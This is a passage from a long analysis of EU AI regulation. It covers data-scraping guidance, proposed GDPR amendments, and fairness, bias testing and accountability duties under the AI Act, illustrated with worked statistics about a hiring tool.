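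The EDPB has since addressed data collection more specifically in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. They cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI or pay others to do so. Under the guidelines, a developer should consider using synthetic data, define precise collection criteria and exclude sites that typically contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping, all before it starts collecting. Afterwards, it could filter out text formatted like personal data, such as email addresses, or replace real data with synthetic data.

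In the forum example, a filter that recognised phone numbers might have removed the woman's number before training, which is much easier than removing it from a finished model. The developer would not necessarily have to tell her that it had used her data, because the EDPB accepts that a company may not need to inform each person if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She might therefore never learn of the use, and so would not know to object.

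The board also recommends scraping from reliable sources, recording the date of the data and validating the data before training. Data protection and data governance requirements overlap here, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the Act requires data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible. A second set of draft guidelines, on anonymisation, was open for comment in September 2026.

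The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the Act fit together, which is not the main subject of any of these documents. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, expected the guidelines later that year. In June, the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *A view from Brussels* (2026), still described them as forthcoming, with a final version possible by the end of the year. They are to cover transparency and risk assessment, among other subjects. For now, companies have to work out for themselves how Article 10's requirement for representative data fits with data minimisation.

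### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Act relies on the GDPR, so changes to the GDPR can affect how far people's privacy is protected from AI even if the Act stays the same. In November 2025, the Commission proposed several such changes in a "Digital Omnibus" separate from the amendment to the Act. Three of them matter most here.

Under the Commission's proposed definition of personal data, information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. If the company had no reasonable means of identifying the patients, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the records. The Court of Justice had held in September 2025 that such data are not always personal for the recipient, so the dispute is partly about whether the proposal restates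 that judgment or goes beyond it.

**Legitimate interest.** A new Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when developing and operating AI.

**Sensitive data.** A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover sensitive data that turn up incidentally in AI training.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition of personal data in a joint opinion in February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list the two bodies as seeing no need for the added provision on legitimate interest, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they would accept it with safeguards. Both accounts may be right, since the bodies could consider the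 provision unnecessary and still accept it on certain conditions. Opinion 28/2024 already allows companies to rely on legitimate interest if they pass the three steps.

The digital rights network EDRi argues in *The Digital Omnibus* that a special rule for AI, even one that seems to repeat existing law, could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. An authority might then assume that training is legitimate and expect the person whose data is used to show otherwise. By contrast, the law and economics blog Truth on the Market supports both AI clauses in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) and complains of an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit to "personal data". It also wanted a body other than the EDPB to interpret the term, as the proposal provides, but the two data protection bodies asked the legislators to delete that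 part.

In April 2026, the member states' draft compromise rejected Article 88c, Agence Europe reported. The position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) again includes provisions on AI training, but keeps the existing definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on personal data if they had a legitimate interest under the GDPR's existing Article 6, and people would have a right to object. The position also includes rules on using sensitive data for training, with safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb had attacked a leaked Irish draft as "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies.

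That phrase overstates the change to legitimate interest, because companies already rely on it and people would keep the right to object. Allowing more processing of sensitive data would be a larger concession, since the GDPR generally prohibits such processing unless a specific exception applies.

Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date is now less certain, because the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that Parliament had paused its talks over divisions within the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group.

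## Fairness and non-discrimination

The GDPR gives its strictest protection to data such as ethnicity, religion and health. But a company needs these data to find out whether its AI system disadvantages people on those grounds, so fairness can conflict with privacy. Fairness is also a broad concept, and the legislators made only parts of it binding.

### Substantive and procedural fairness

The expert group acknowledged that people understand fairness in many ways and described two dimensions of it. The substantive dimension is an equal and just distribution of benefits and burdens, and freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation. The procedural dimension is the ability to contest a decision and seek effective redress, which people can do only if they can find out who is accountable for the decision and how it was made.

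An employer can achieve substantive fairness without procedural fairness, or the reverse. If its software keeps rejecting good applicants from one ethnic group, even a generous appeals procedure helps only those who appeal. Software that treats every group alike will still misread some CVs, and the people who sent them need a way to object.

The matching requirement, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", begins with avoiding unfair bias. Developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect data, where possible, and check the system's design as well as its data. They should also make products usable by people regardless of age, gender or disability. The group advised them to consult people the system may affect and to keep asking for feedback once it is in use. For example, an employer introducing AI at work should inform and consult its workers throughout.

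In its assessment list, the group asked developers whether they had a working definition of fairness, had considered other definitions and had a way to measure fairness. It did not recommend a definition.

### The parts that became duties

| What the Guidelines ask for | Closest rule in the Act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unfair bias | Bias checks for high-risk systems (Articles 9, 10 and 15); ban on social scoring (Article 5) | Yes |
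| Accessibility | Accessibility requirements for high-risk systems (Article 16) | Yes |
| Ability to contest a decision | Complaint and explanation, but no review of the decision (Articles 85 and 86) | Partly |
| Participation and diverse teams | Codes of conduct (Article 95) | No |
| Just distribution of benefits and costs | None | No |

The AI Act's main rule on bias is in Article 10, among the provisions on data quality. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not define "bias".

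*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for public bodies that combat discrimination, describes a CV-screening tool that has learned to associate career breaks and short-term contracts with poor performance. The tool could disadvantage people who took parental leave. A provider that found this pattern could remove the information about breaks, or add records of people who returned from leave and did well.

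*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out that Article 10 covers the data that go into a system but not the system's decisions. Bias can also come from design choices, such as what the developers train the model to predict. Meding is right about the wording of Article 10, but other provisions narrow the gap. Under Article 9, providers must identify risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Commission's draft of that article did not mention fundamental rights, and the Council added them in 2022. The measures of discriminatory effects in the technical documentation also concern a system's decisions. In practice, a provider can hardly judge whether its data will lead to discrimination without running the system and checking whom it rejects.

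Article 15 does address outputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after sale. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it rejects nearly everyone from one group, it collects almost no data that could correct its low scores for that group. Providers must eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. If a provider instead retrains the tool and releases a new version, this rule may not apply, but Article 10 would still apply to the new training data.

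The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of harm:

- unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from
- unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

A city would probably breach the AI Act's ban on social scoring if its AI system scored residents' conduct and moved people down the housing list for returning library books late. A bank that refuses a loan because of missed payments would not normally breach it, since missed payments are relevant to the decision. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities, but the final ban also covers private companies. The ban is wider than equality law in one respect, because it also protects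 people who belong to no legally protected group.

Article 16 refers to two existing directives on accessibility. One covers the websites and apps of public bodies, and the other covers certain consumer products and services, such as smartphones, online shops and banking. It is unclear how much the article adds for software outside those categories, such as a recruiter's internal screening tool.

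### What the legislators left to equality law and voluntary codes

Article 10 of the AI Act refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", which means mainly the EU's equality directives, and the Act adds no definition of its own. According to Meding, the directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, intentionally or not. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but an organisation can justify such a rule by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means. Many AI cases will probably be indirect, because developers seldom give a system someone's ethnicity as an input.

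The EU directive on race discrimination covers employment, education, social protection and access to goods and services, while the main directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. A letting agency whose software rejects older tenants may therefore breach national law without breaching either directive.

Some groups have no protection. Mittelstadt gives the example of people who pay higher prices because of their web browser and search history. Developers who follow the Guidelines should at least consider such a case. Article 10 might cover it through its reference to fundamental rights, but only if the system is high-risk.

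Under the AI Act, involving the people a system affects is voluntary. The codes of conduct under Article 95 may include commitments to involve them and to form diverse development teams. Employers must tell workers about a high-risk system but do not have to consult them.

### A hiring tool with unequal results

Suppose a provider tests a CV-screening tool on 200 applicants from the ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. The tool selects 60 of the majority applicants and 18 of the minority applicants.

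60 ÷ 200 = 30 percent

18 ÷ 100 = 18 percent

18 ÷ 30 = 0.6

A minority applicant is therefore 60 percent as likely as a majority applicant to reach the next stage. But if the provider has not recorded applicants' ethnicity, it knows only that the tool selected 78 of 300 people, or 26 percent. The total would be the same if the tool had selected 26 percent of each group, or 52 majority applicants and 26 minority applicants.

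Deleting ethnicity from the data does not make an AI system fair, because other information can stand in for it. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) mentions postcodes, employment history and spending patterns as substitutes for race in credit scoring. In hiring, schools and hobbies can reveal an applicant's sex. Deleting the sensitive information may also leave the provider unable to measure any bias that remains.

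The ratio of 0.6 does not prove discrimination either. It could be due to chance, though that is unlikely here. If the tool were equally likely to select applicants from both groups, a gap this large would arise in about one test in 40. With only 20 majority and 10 minority applicants, rates like these would be very weak evidence of discrimination.

Applicants might also differ in the jobs they want. In the next table, the tool screens for two jobs and, for each job, selects the same share of each group.

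| Job | Majority selected | Minority selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Office | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The overall ratio is still 0.6 because most minority applicants chose the office job, which is harder to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. This explanation would count in the employer's favour, unless the employer had steered minority applicants towards the office job.

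A job requirement that puts a group at a disadvantage, such as a licence that fewer minority applicants hold, may still be lawful if the employer can justify it.

Equal selection rates can still hide discrimination. Suppose the tool selected 30 of the 100 minority applicants, the same share as for the majority, but these were 28 of 60 men and 2 of 40 women. A test by ethnicity alone would show no disparity. Lawyers use the term intersectional discrimination for a disadvantage that arises from the combination of two characteristics, here ethnicity and sex. Meding considers it unsettled how far the Court of Justice recognises this as a separate category.

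### How two fairness measures conflict

Computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure fairness. Demographic parity requires the hiring tool to select the same share of applicants from each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same share of suitable applicants from each group. The tool fails demographic parity but could still meet equality of opportunity.

Suppose the provider's records list 100 of the 200 majority applicants and 30 of the 100 minority applicants as suitable, including everyone the tool selected. The tool therefore selected 60 percent of the suitable applicants in each group, 60 of 100 in the majority and 18 of 30 in the minority.

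To reach demographic parity without rejecting more majority applicants, the tool would have to select 12 more people from the minority. If it selected the 12 remaining suitable ones, it would select 100 percent of suitable minority applicants but only 60 percent of suitable majority applicants, and so fail equality of opportunity. If it selected 12 unsuitable ones instead, it would satisfy both measures, but it would have selected unsuitable people only from the minority. That would breach a stricter measure, equalised odds, which requires the tool to select the same share of suitable people from each group and the same share of unsuitable people from each group.

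The conflict with equalised odds does not depend on these particular numbers. For any group:

share selected = (share suitable × rate at which the tool selects suitable people) + (share unsuitable × rate at which it selects unsuitable people)

A tool may select suitable people at the same rate in two groups, and unsuitable people at the same rate in both. If the groups have different shares of suitable people, the tool must then select different shares of the two groups. The only exception is a tool that selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would be useless for telling them apart.

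Equality of opportunity depends on the records of who is suitable, although it looks like the better measure for hiring. If these records come from managers who underrated minority staff, 50 of the minority applicants might have been suitable, not the recorded 30. The tool would then have found only 18 of 50, or 36 percent, while appearing to treat the groups equally. Demographic parity does not rely on the managers' judgements, so it can draw attention to a problem that equality of opportunity misses.

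### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Whichever measure the provider chooses, it has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so the provider can use them if it has a normal legal basis. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data, so the provider needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to use them.

In the original Article 10(5), the legislators created an exception for providers of high-risk systems. They described it in *Recital 70* as a way to protect others from discrimination, which they treated as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds that the GDPR accepts. The processing had to be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider also had to meet six conditions on top of the GDPR's own rules:

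1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider technically limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not send the data to other parties or give them access.
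5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and could not use others.

The 2026 amendment replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the strict necessity test and the six conditions remain, but the exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Article 4a allows these organisations to look for bias under the exception but does not require them to.

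In recital 9 of the amendment (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), the legislators reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk tier can also harm people. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. They also wanted the exception to apply before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can prepare.

The change matters for the hiring tool because people usually apply to employers, not to the provider. An employer may now use data on ethnicity to check the tool's results itself. The fourth condition bars it from sending the provider a list of names and ethnic groups, but it could send totals, such as 18 of 100.

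The privacy objection is that each such check creates a new record of people's ethnicity or religion. Someone could steal the record, or the company could later use it for another purpose, including the discrimination it was meant to prevent. People from groups that have suffered persecution have good reason to fear such records. The amendment increases the danger, because any company with an AI system might now claim to need the data. The exception also cannot guarantee good results, because applicants can refuse to state their ethnicity. If those who expect discrimination refuse most often, the figures will be misleading.

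But not knowing applicants' ethnicity protects the company more than the applicants. The tool can disadvantage minority applicants through their postcodes whether or not anyone records their ethnicity, and without that data nobody can detect this. The provider also needs the data only for a test, on a limited number of people and for a limited time.

The reply is convincing for high-risk systems, because the provider has to look for bias and act on what it finds. It is weaker for other systems, where a company may start collecting sensitive data even though the Act does not require it to correct a bias. The requirement of strict necessity should stop companies from collecting such data out of curiosity, but only if data protection authorities check.

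Article 4a permits the use of special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, which could include adjusting a model during training. It does not permit a bank to use ethnicity as an ordinary factor in deciding who gets a loan, which could also be direct discrimination. Some technical advice ignores this limit. Danesi, who works at the bank UniCredit, and colleagues recommend first training a model on all available variables, including sensitive ones, because removing them can make results less fair.

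### Whether the law should set a measure

The Act does not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap between groups is too large. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act has no equivalent of the rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact.

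The provider of the hiring tool could therefore pass its own test by choosing equality of opportunity, even though the same tool would fail under demographic parity with a minimum ratio of 0.8. Meding uses the term "fairness hacking" for picking whichever measure makes a system look fair. Requiring providers to define the metric in advance makes this harder, but a provider can usually guess which measure will suit it.

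In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act's lack of quantifiable measures. They argue that the resulting uncertainty exposes companies to liability and could deter investment, and that systems may perpetuate existing biases. They also object that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and that no rule requires companies to show how fair their systems are.

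One proposal is a public dashboard on which companies would report the results of yearly self-assessments. It would show several fairness measures, the number of people affected and whether an independent body had audited the figures, with filters for characteristics such as sex or religion.

Teodorescu and colleagues cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the final Act, but the criticism about measures still holds. They go too far in claiming that companies need not show how fair a system is, since authorities can see the provider's discrimination metrics in the technical documentation, although the public cannot.

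Their own terms and figures also need correction. They define interpretability in two ways, and they define equalised odds by pairing the share of suitable people a system selects with the share it misses. These always add up to 100 percent, so the second adds no information. They also calculate that seven protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores, which is the number of ways to order seven things. Order does not matter here, so there are 127 possible combinations of one or more characteristics, though each can contain many groups.

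Mittelstadt argues that the measure should depend on context. European courts have rarely set a numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. They have decided case by case, using phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" to compare how many people in each group a rule disadvantages. A fixed ratio would be hard to reconcile with that case law. It could also mislead. In the hiring example, a ratio of 0.6 can have an innocent explanation, and a ratio of 1 can occur even when nearly all minority women are rejected.

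Mittelstadt therefore advises equality bodies to insist that providers use a range of measures, not one test for every system, and that they check small and intersectional groups as well as large ones. European technical standards may specify methods, but Mittelstadt does not expect them to settle which differences are unlawful. One planned standard refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which would make the companies' preferences part of the definition of bias.

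Teodorescu and colleagues would let users choose the criteria that suit an application, and their dashboard would carry a warning that no AI is completely unbiased. They agree with Mittelstadt that companies should report several measures, but they would publish the results. Publication seems the more useful reform, because a provider gains less from picking a flattering measure if everyone can see the others.

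### How far the Act helps a victim of discrimination

If the tool rejects a minority applicant in 2028, the notice and explanation she can get from the employer need not include other applicants' results, so she may never suspect discrimination. Mittelstadt notes that people used to recognize unfair treatment partly by comparing experiences, which is harder when software makes separate decisions about people who don't know each other.

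Under equality law, an applicant who suspects discrimination only has to establish facts from which a court can presume it. The employer then has to prove that it did not discriminate. Statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof, though Mittelstadt warns that courts do not always admit them. They are also hard to get. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it.

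The Act helps indirectly, because it requires the provider to produce and keep evidence that might not otherwise exist. An equality body designated by its government under Article 77 could use its access to documents and tests to discover the gap between 30 and 18 percent and support her claim. It would need the staff and expertise to investigate. The provider may have deleted the data on ethnicity by then, as Article 4a requires, so the body may have to rely on the recorded results or arrange a new test.

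Meding concludes that the high-risk rules do not clearly provide for individual rights and that equality law still governs most discriminatory outputs. But the categories in equality law do not easily fit systems that combine hundreds of variables. Capellà i Ricart (2025) argues that algorithmic discrimination is pushing equality law towards a more sophisticated approach to inequality.

Equality law and the AI Act place responsibility on different companies. A job applicant's claim under equality law is normally against the employer, while the Act's main duties on bias fall on the provider of the AI tool. An employer that bought the tool in good faith may therefore have to justify results it cannot explain, using evidence that the provider holds.

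## Accountability

When a hiring tool produces unfair results, the employer can blame the provider's software, and the provider can blame how the employer used it. Accountability concerns who has to answer, to whom, for what and with what consequences. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under the Act's high-risk rules, the provider of the hiring tool will answer to a national authority for the quality of its training data, and the authority will be able to fine it or order the tool off the market.

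Accountability differs from responsibility, liability and transparency. An engineer whose job is to clean the training data is responsible for that task even if nobody ever checks the work. A company is liable when the law can make it pay for a harm, sometimes even if it was not at fault. It is transparent if outsiders can see what it does, but people who read its published reports may have no power to question or penalise it.

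### The four parts in the Guidelines

The expert group wanted accountability mechanisms before and after an organisation puts an AI system into use, and it divided the requirement into four parts.

Auditability means that assessors can examine the algorithms, the data and the design process. The European Commission's summary of the requirement gives auditability a key role, especially for critical applications. The group wanted independent auditors to be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights, but it did not expect companies to publish their trade secrets.

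Organisations should also identify, document and reduce the harm their systems may do. Whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who report legitimate concerns should be protected.

Where two requirements conflict, the organisation should record which trade-off it made and why, and whoever decided should answer for the choice. If it finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form.

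The last part is redress. People who suffer an unjust harm should have an accessible way to get it put right, for example through a new decision or compensation.

| Part of the requirement | Closest rules in the Act | Who receives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Quality management (Article 17); conformity assessment (Article 43); access to files (Article 74) | Authorities; sometimes an outside assessor |
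| Reporting of negative impacts | Impact assessment (Article 27); monitoring (Article 72); incident reports (Article 73); protection of whistle-blowers (Article 87) | Authorities |
| Documented trade-offs | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Authorities |
| Redress | Complaint (Article 85); explanation (Article 86) | The affected person, in part |

The AI Act covers trade-offs more narrowly than the expert group's guidelines. Annex IV covers trade-offs in the technical solutions a provider adopts to comply with the Act, such as accepting slightly lower accuracy for better security. The expert group also considered conflicts between values, and it wanted some projects to stop. The Act has no equivalent rule outside its list of bans. For high-risk systems, the provider itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

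### The provider's internal controls

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system. It has thirteen elements, including design control, testing, data management and procedures for reporting incidents. The last element is an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for under the other twelve. If a test showed that the hiring tool selected 30 percent of one group and 18 percent of another, the framework should make clear who had to decide whether to release the tool.

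This is accountability inside the company, where employees answer to their managers. An authority can examine the paperwork for ten years after the AI system goes on sale, but the Act lets the company decide how senior the person in charge must be. Small companies can run simpler quality management systems if they still ensure compliance. A bank that develops its own scoring software can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, but it still needs the Act's procedures for managing risk, monitoring the AI system and reporting incidents.

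Before it is sold, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
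| Biometric system, if standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider |
| AI in a product covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law specifies |

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. It must be independent of the provider, and its staff may not help design the systems they assess or sell consultancy on them. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under the amended Act, as published by Osborne Clarke, the manufacturer of a regulated product does not need an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

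There are practical reasons to let providers assess their own systems: they know them best, outside assessors with the right skills are scarce, and an authority can inspect the systems later. But a requirement such as "sufficiently representative" data calls for judgement, and the provider of the hiring tool makes money only if it judges its data good enough. The expert group asked that independent audits be possible. The Act allows authorities to obtain the provider's documents and data sets, but it does not require an independent assessment of a hiring tool before employers start using it.

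### What harmonised standards do

Vague requirements make it hard to hold a provider to account, because the provider and the authority can disagree about what the law demands. Harmonised standards are supposed to fix this. The process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a particular requirement.
2. Their committees draft and adopt it.
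3. The Commission assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption that it meets the requirement, so an authority that disagrees has to show why the system still falls short.

Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that does not use one has to demonstrate by other means that it complies.

Work on the harmonised standards is more than a year behind schedule. According to the European Parliament, the only one published by October 2026 was on quality management. That standard covers a company's procedures, so a provider could follow it faithfully and still sell a tool that selects minority applicants at a much lower rate than other applicants.

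It is also unclear how much legal protection this standard can give. The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, such as data quality and accuracy, but quality management is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for both sections, so a provider could argue that the legislators meant to include quality management.

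Without a harmonised standard, providers of biometric systems face stricter checks because they have to use a notified body. Checks on hiring and credit systems become looser, since providers still assess themselves but have no agreed criteria. If the delay continues, or if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. This power may prove important because one planned standard would define bias in terms of what providers and deployers do not want.

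There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission presents the code of practice for these models as a comparable tool, but signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

### What deployers answer for

Article 26 makes the employer that uses the hiring tool accountable for its own conduct. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign people with the necessary training, authority and support to oversee it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

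Under Article 25, an employer can also take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would then have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer without much of the information it needs to fulfil the provider's duties.

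Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The bank in the loan example would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, although being refused a job can harm someone as much as being refused a loan.

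Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not require it to consult the people affected. A deployer that is a public authority also has to put a summary in the EU database, but a bank does not. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but a deployer that copies too much may overlook harms that have little to do with personal data.

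The duty to assess possible harm could still make a difference. If a bank has to write down which borrowers its software may harm, it will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the problem. An authority or court that reads the assessment could use it as evidence against the bank.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The provider's duties continue after the sale. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. After the amendment, it only has to issue guidance with a template, by September 2027. If a provider concludes that its system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

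Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
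|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect them, such as an equality authority.

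Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can therefore be a serious incident, a broader concept than an accident in ordinary product safety law. Providers may rarely report such discrimination, however, because it is less obvious than a death. A provider that finds unequal selection rates can argue that they have a lawful explanation and so need not be reported. Neither article requires anyone to tell the rejected applicants.

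### Complaints

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not harm them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The article does not give the complainant a right to a decision, a deadline or a remedy.

Other parties have stronger procedural rights than complainants. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. A company that the Office is investigating receives the preliminary findings, can see much of the file and can challenge a fine in court. Complainants themselves have a stronger position when the accused is an EU institution, because the European Data Protection Supervisor must then involve them closely in the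 proceedings.

The GDPR offers individuals more remedies than the AI Act. A person who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if the authority fails to tell them about the progress or outcome within three months. They can also sue the company that used their data directly and claim compensation, including for distress. A loan applicant with a complaint about both their credit score and the use of their personal data would do well to start with the GDPR.

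Two other provisions partly make up for the weakness of Article 85. The EU's whistle-blower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act in the course of their work, as the expert group wanted. Legislators also added the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits. A group of borrowers could benefit from such a lawsuit, though any compensation would depend on other EU or national law. Job applicants are in a weaker position because they do not normally count as consumers.

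### Fines

Article 99 sets three levels of fines. For most companies, the maximum at each level is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table gives the figures for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and adds the highest level under the GDPR.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million | 7% | €140 million |
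| High-risk or disclosure duties | €15 million | 3% | €60 million |
| Misleading an authority | €7.5 million | 1% | €20 million |
| GDPR, top level | €20 million | 4% | €80 million |

These amounts are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct.

The lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies. A provider with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for breaching its high-risk duties. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million fell from €15 million to €3 million for a high-risk breach, but is still €35 million for a banned practice.

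The list of provisions that carry the 3 percent fine omits Article 27, on impact assessments, and Article 86, on explanations, so a bank that skips the assessment or refuses to explain a loan decision does not risk that fine. It may still face a national penalty, because Article 99 also requires member states to set penalties for every infringement. These penalties can differ between countries, and each state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which are among the main organisations that must carry out impact assessments.

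The European Parliament had proposed Articles 27 and 86 during the negotiations, so their omission from the list may have begun as an oversight. That explanation became less convincing in July 2026, when the legislators amended the list to add duties to share information under Article 25 but again left out both articles.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. The list omits Article 73, although it covers the provider's duty to have reporting procedures through Articles 16 and 17. To fine a provider at this level for a single missing report, an authority would probably have to argue that the provider's quality management system had failed.

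The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises. It can impose fines at the 3 percent level for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company complies. For the company in the table, that is €2 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05, or about €274,000 a day. These fines go into the EU budget, so the person who complained receives none of the money.

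### Compensation

The Act gives nobody a right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue under national law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, a link that is difficult for an outsider to prove. The claimant would normally still have had to show that the company was at fault. One of the Commission's examples of a claimant was a person who had suffered discrimination in recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

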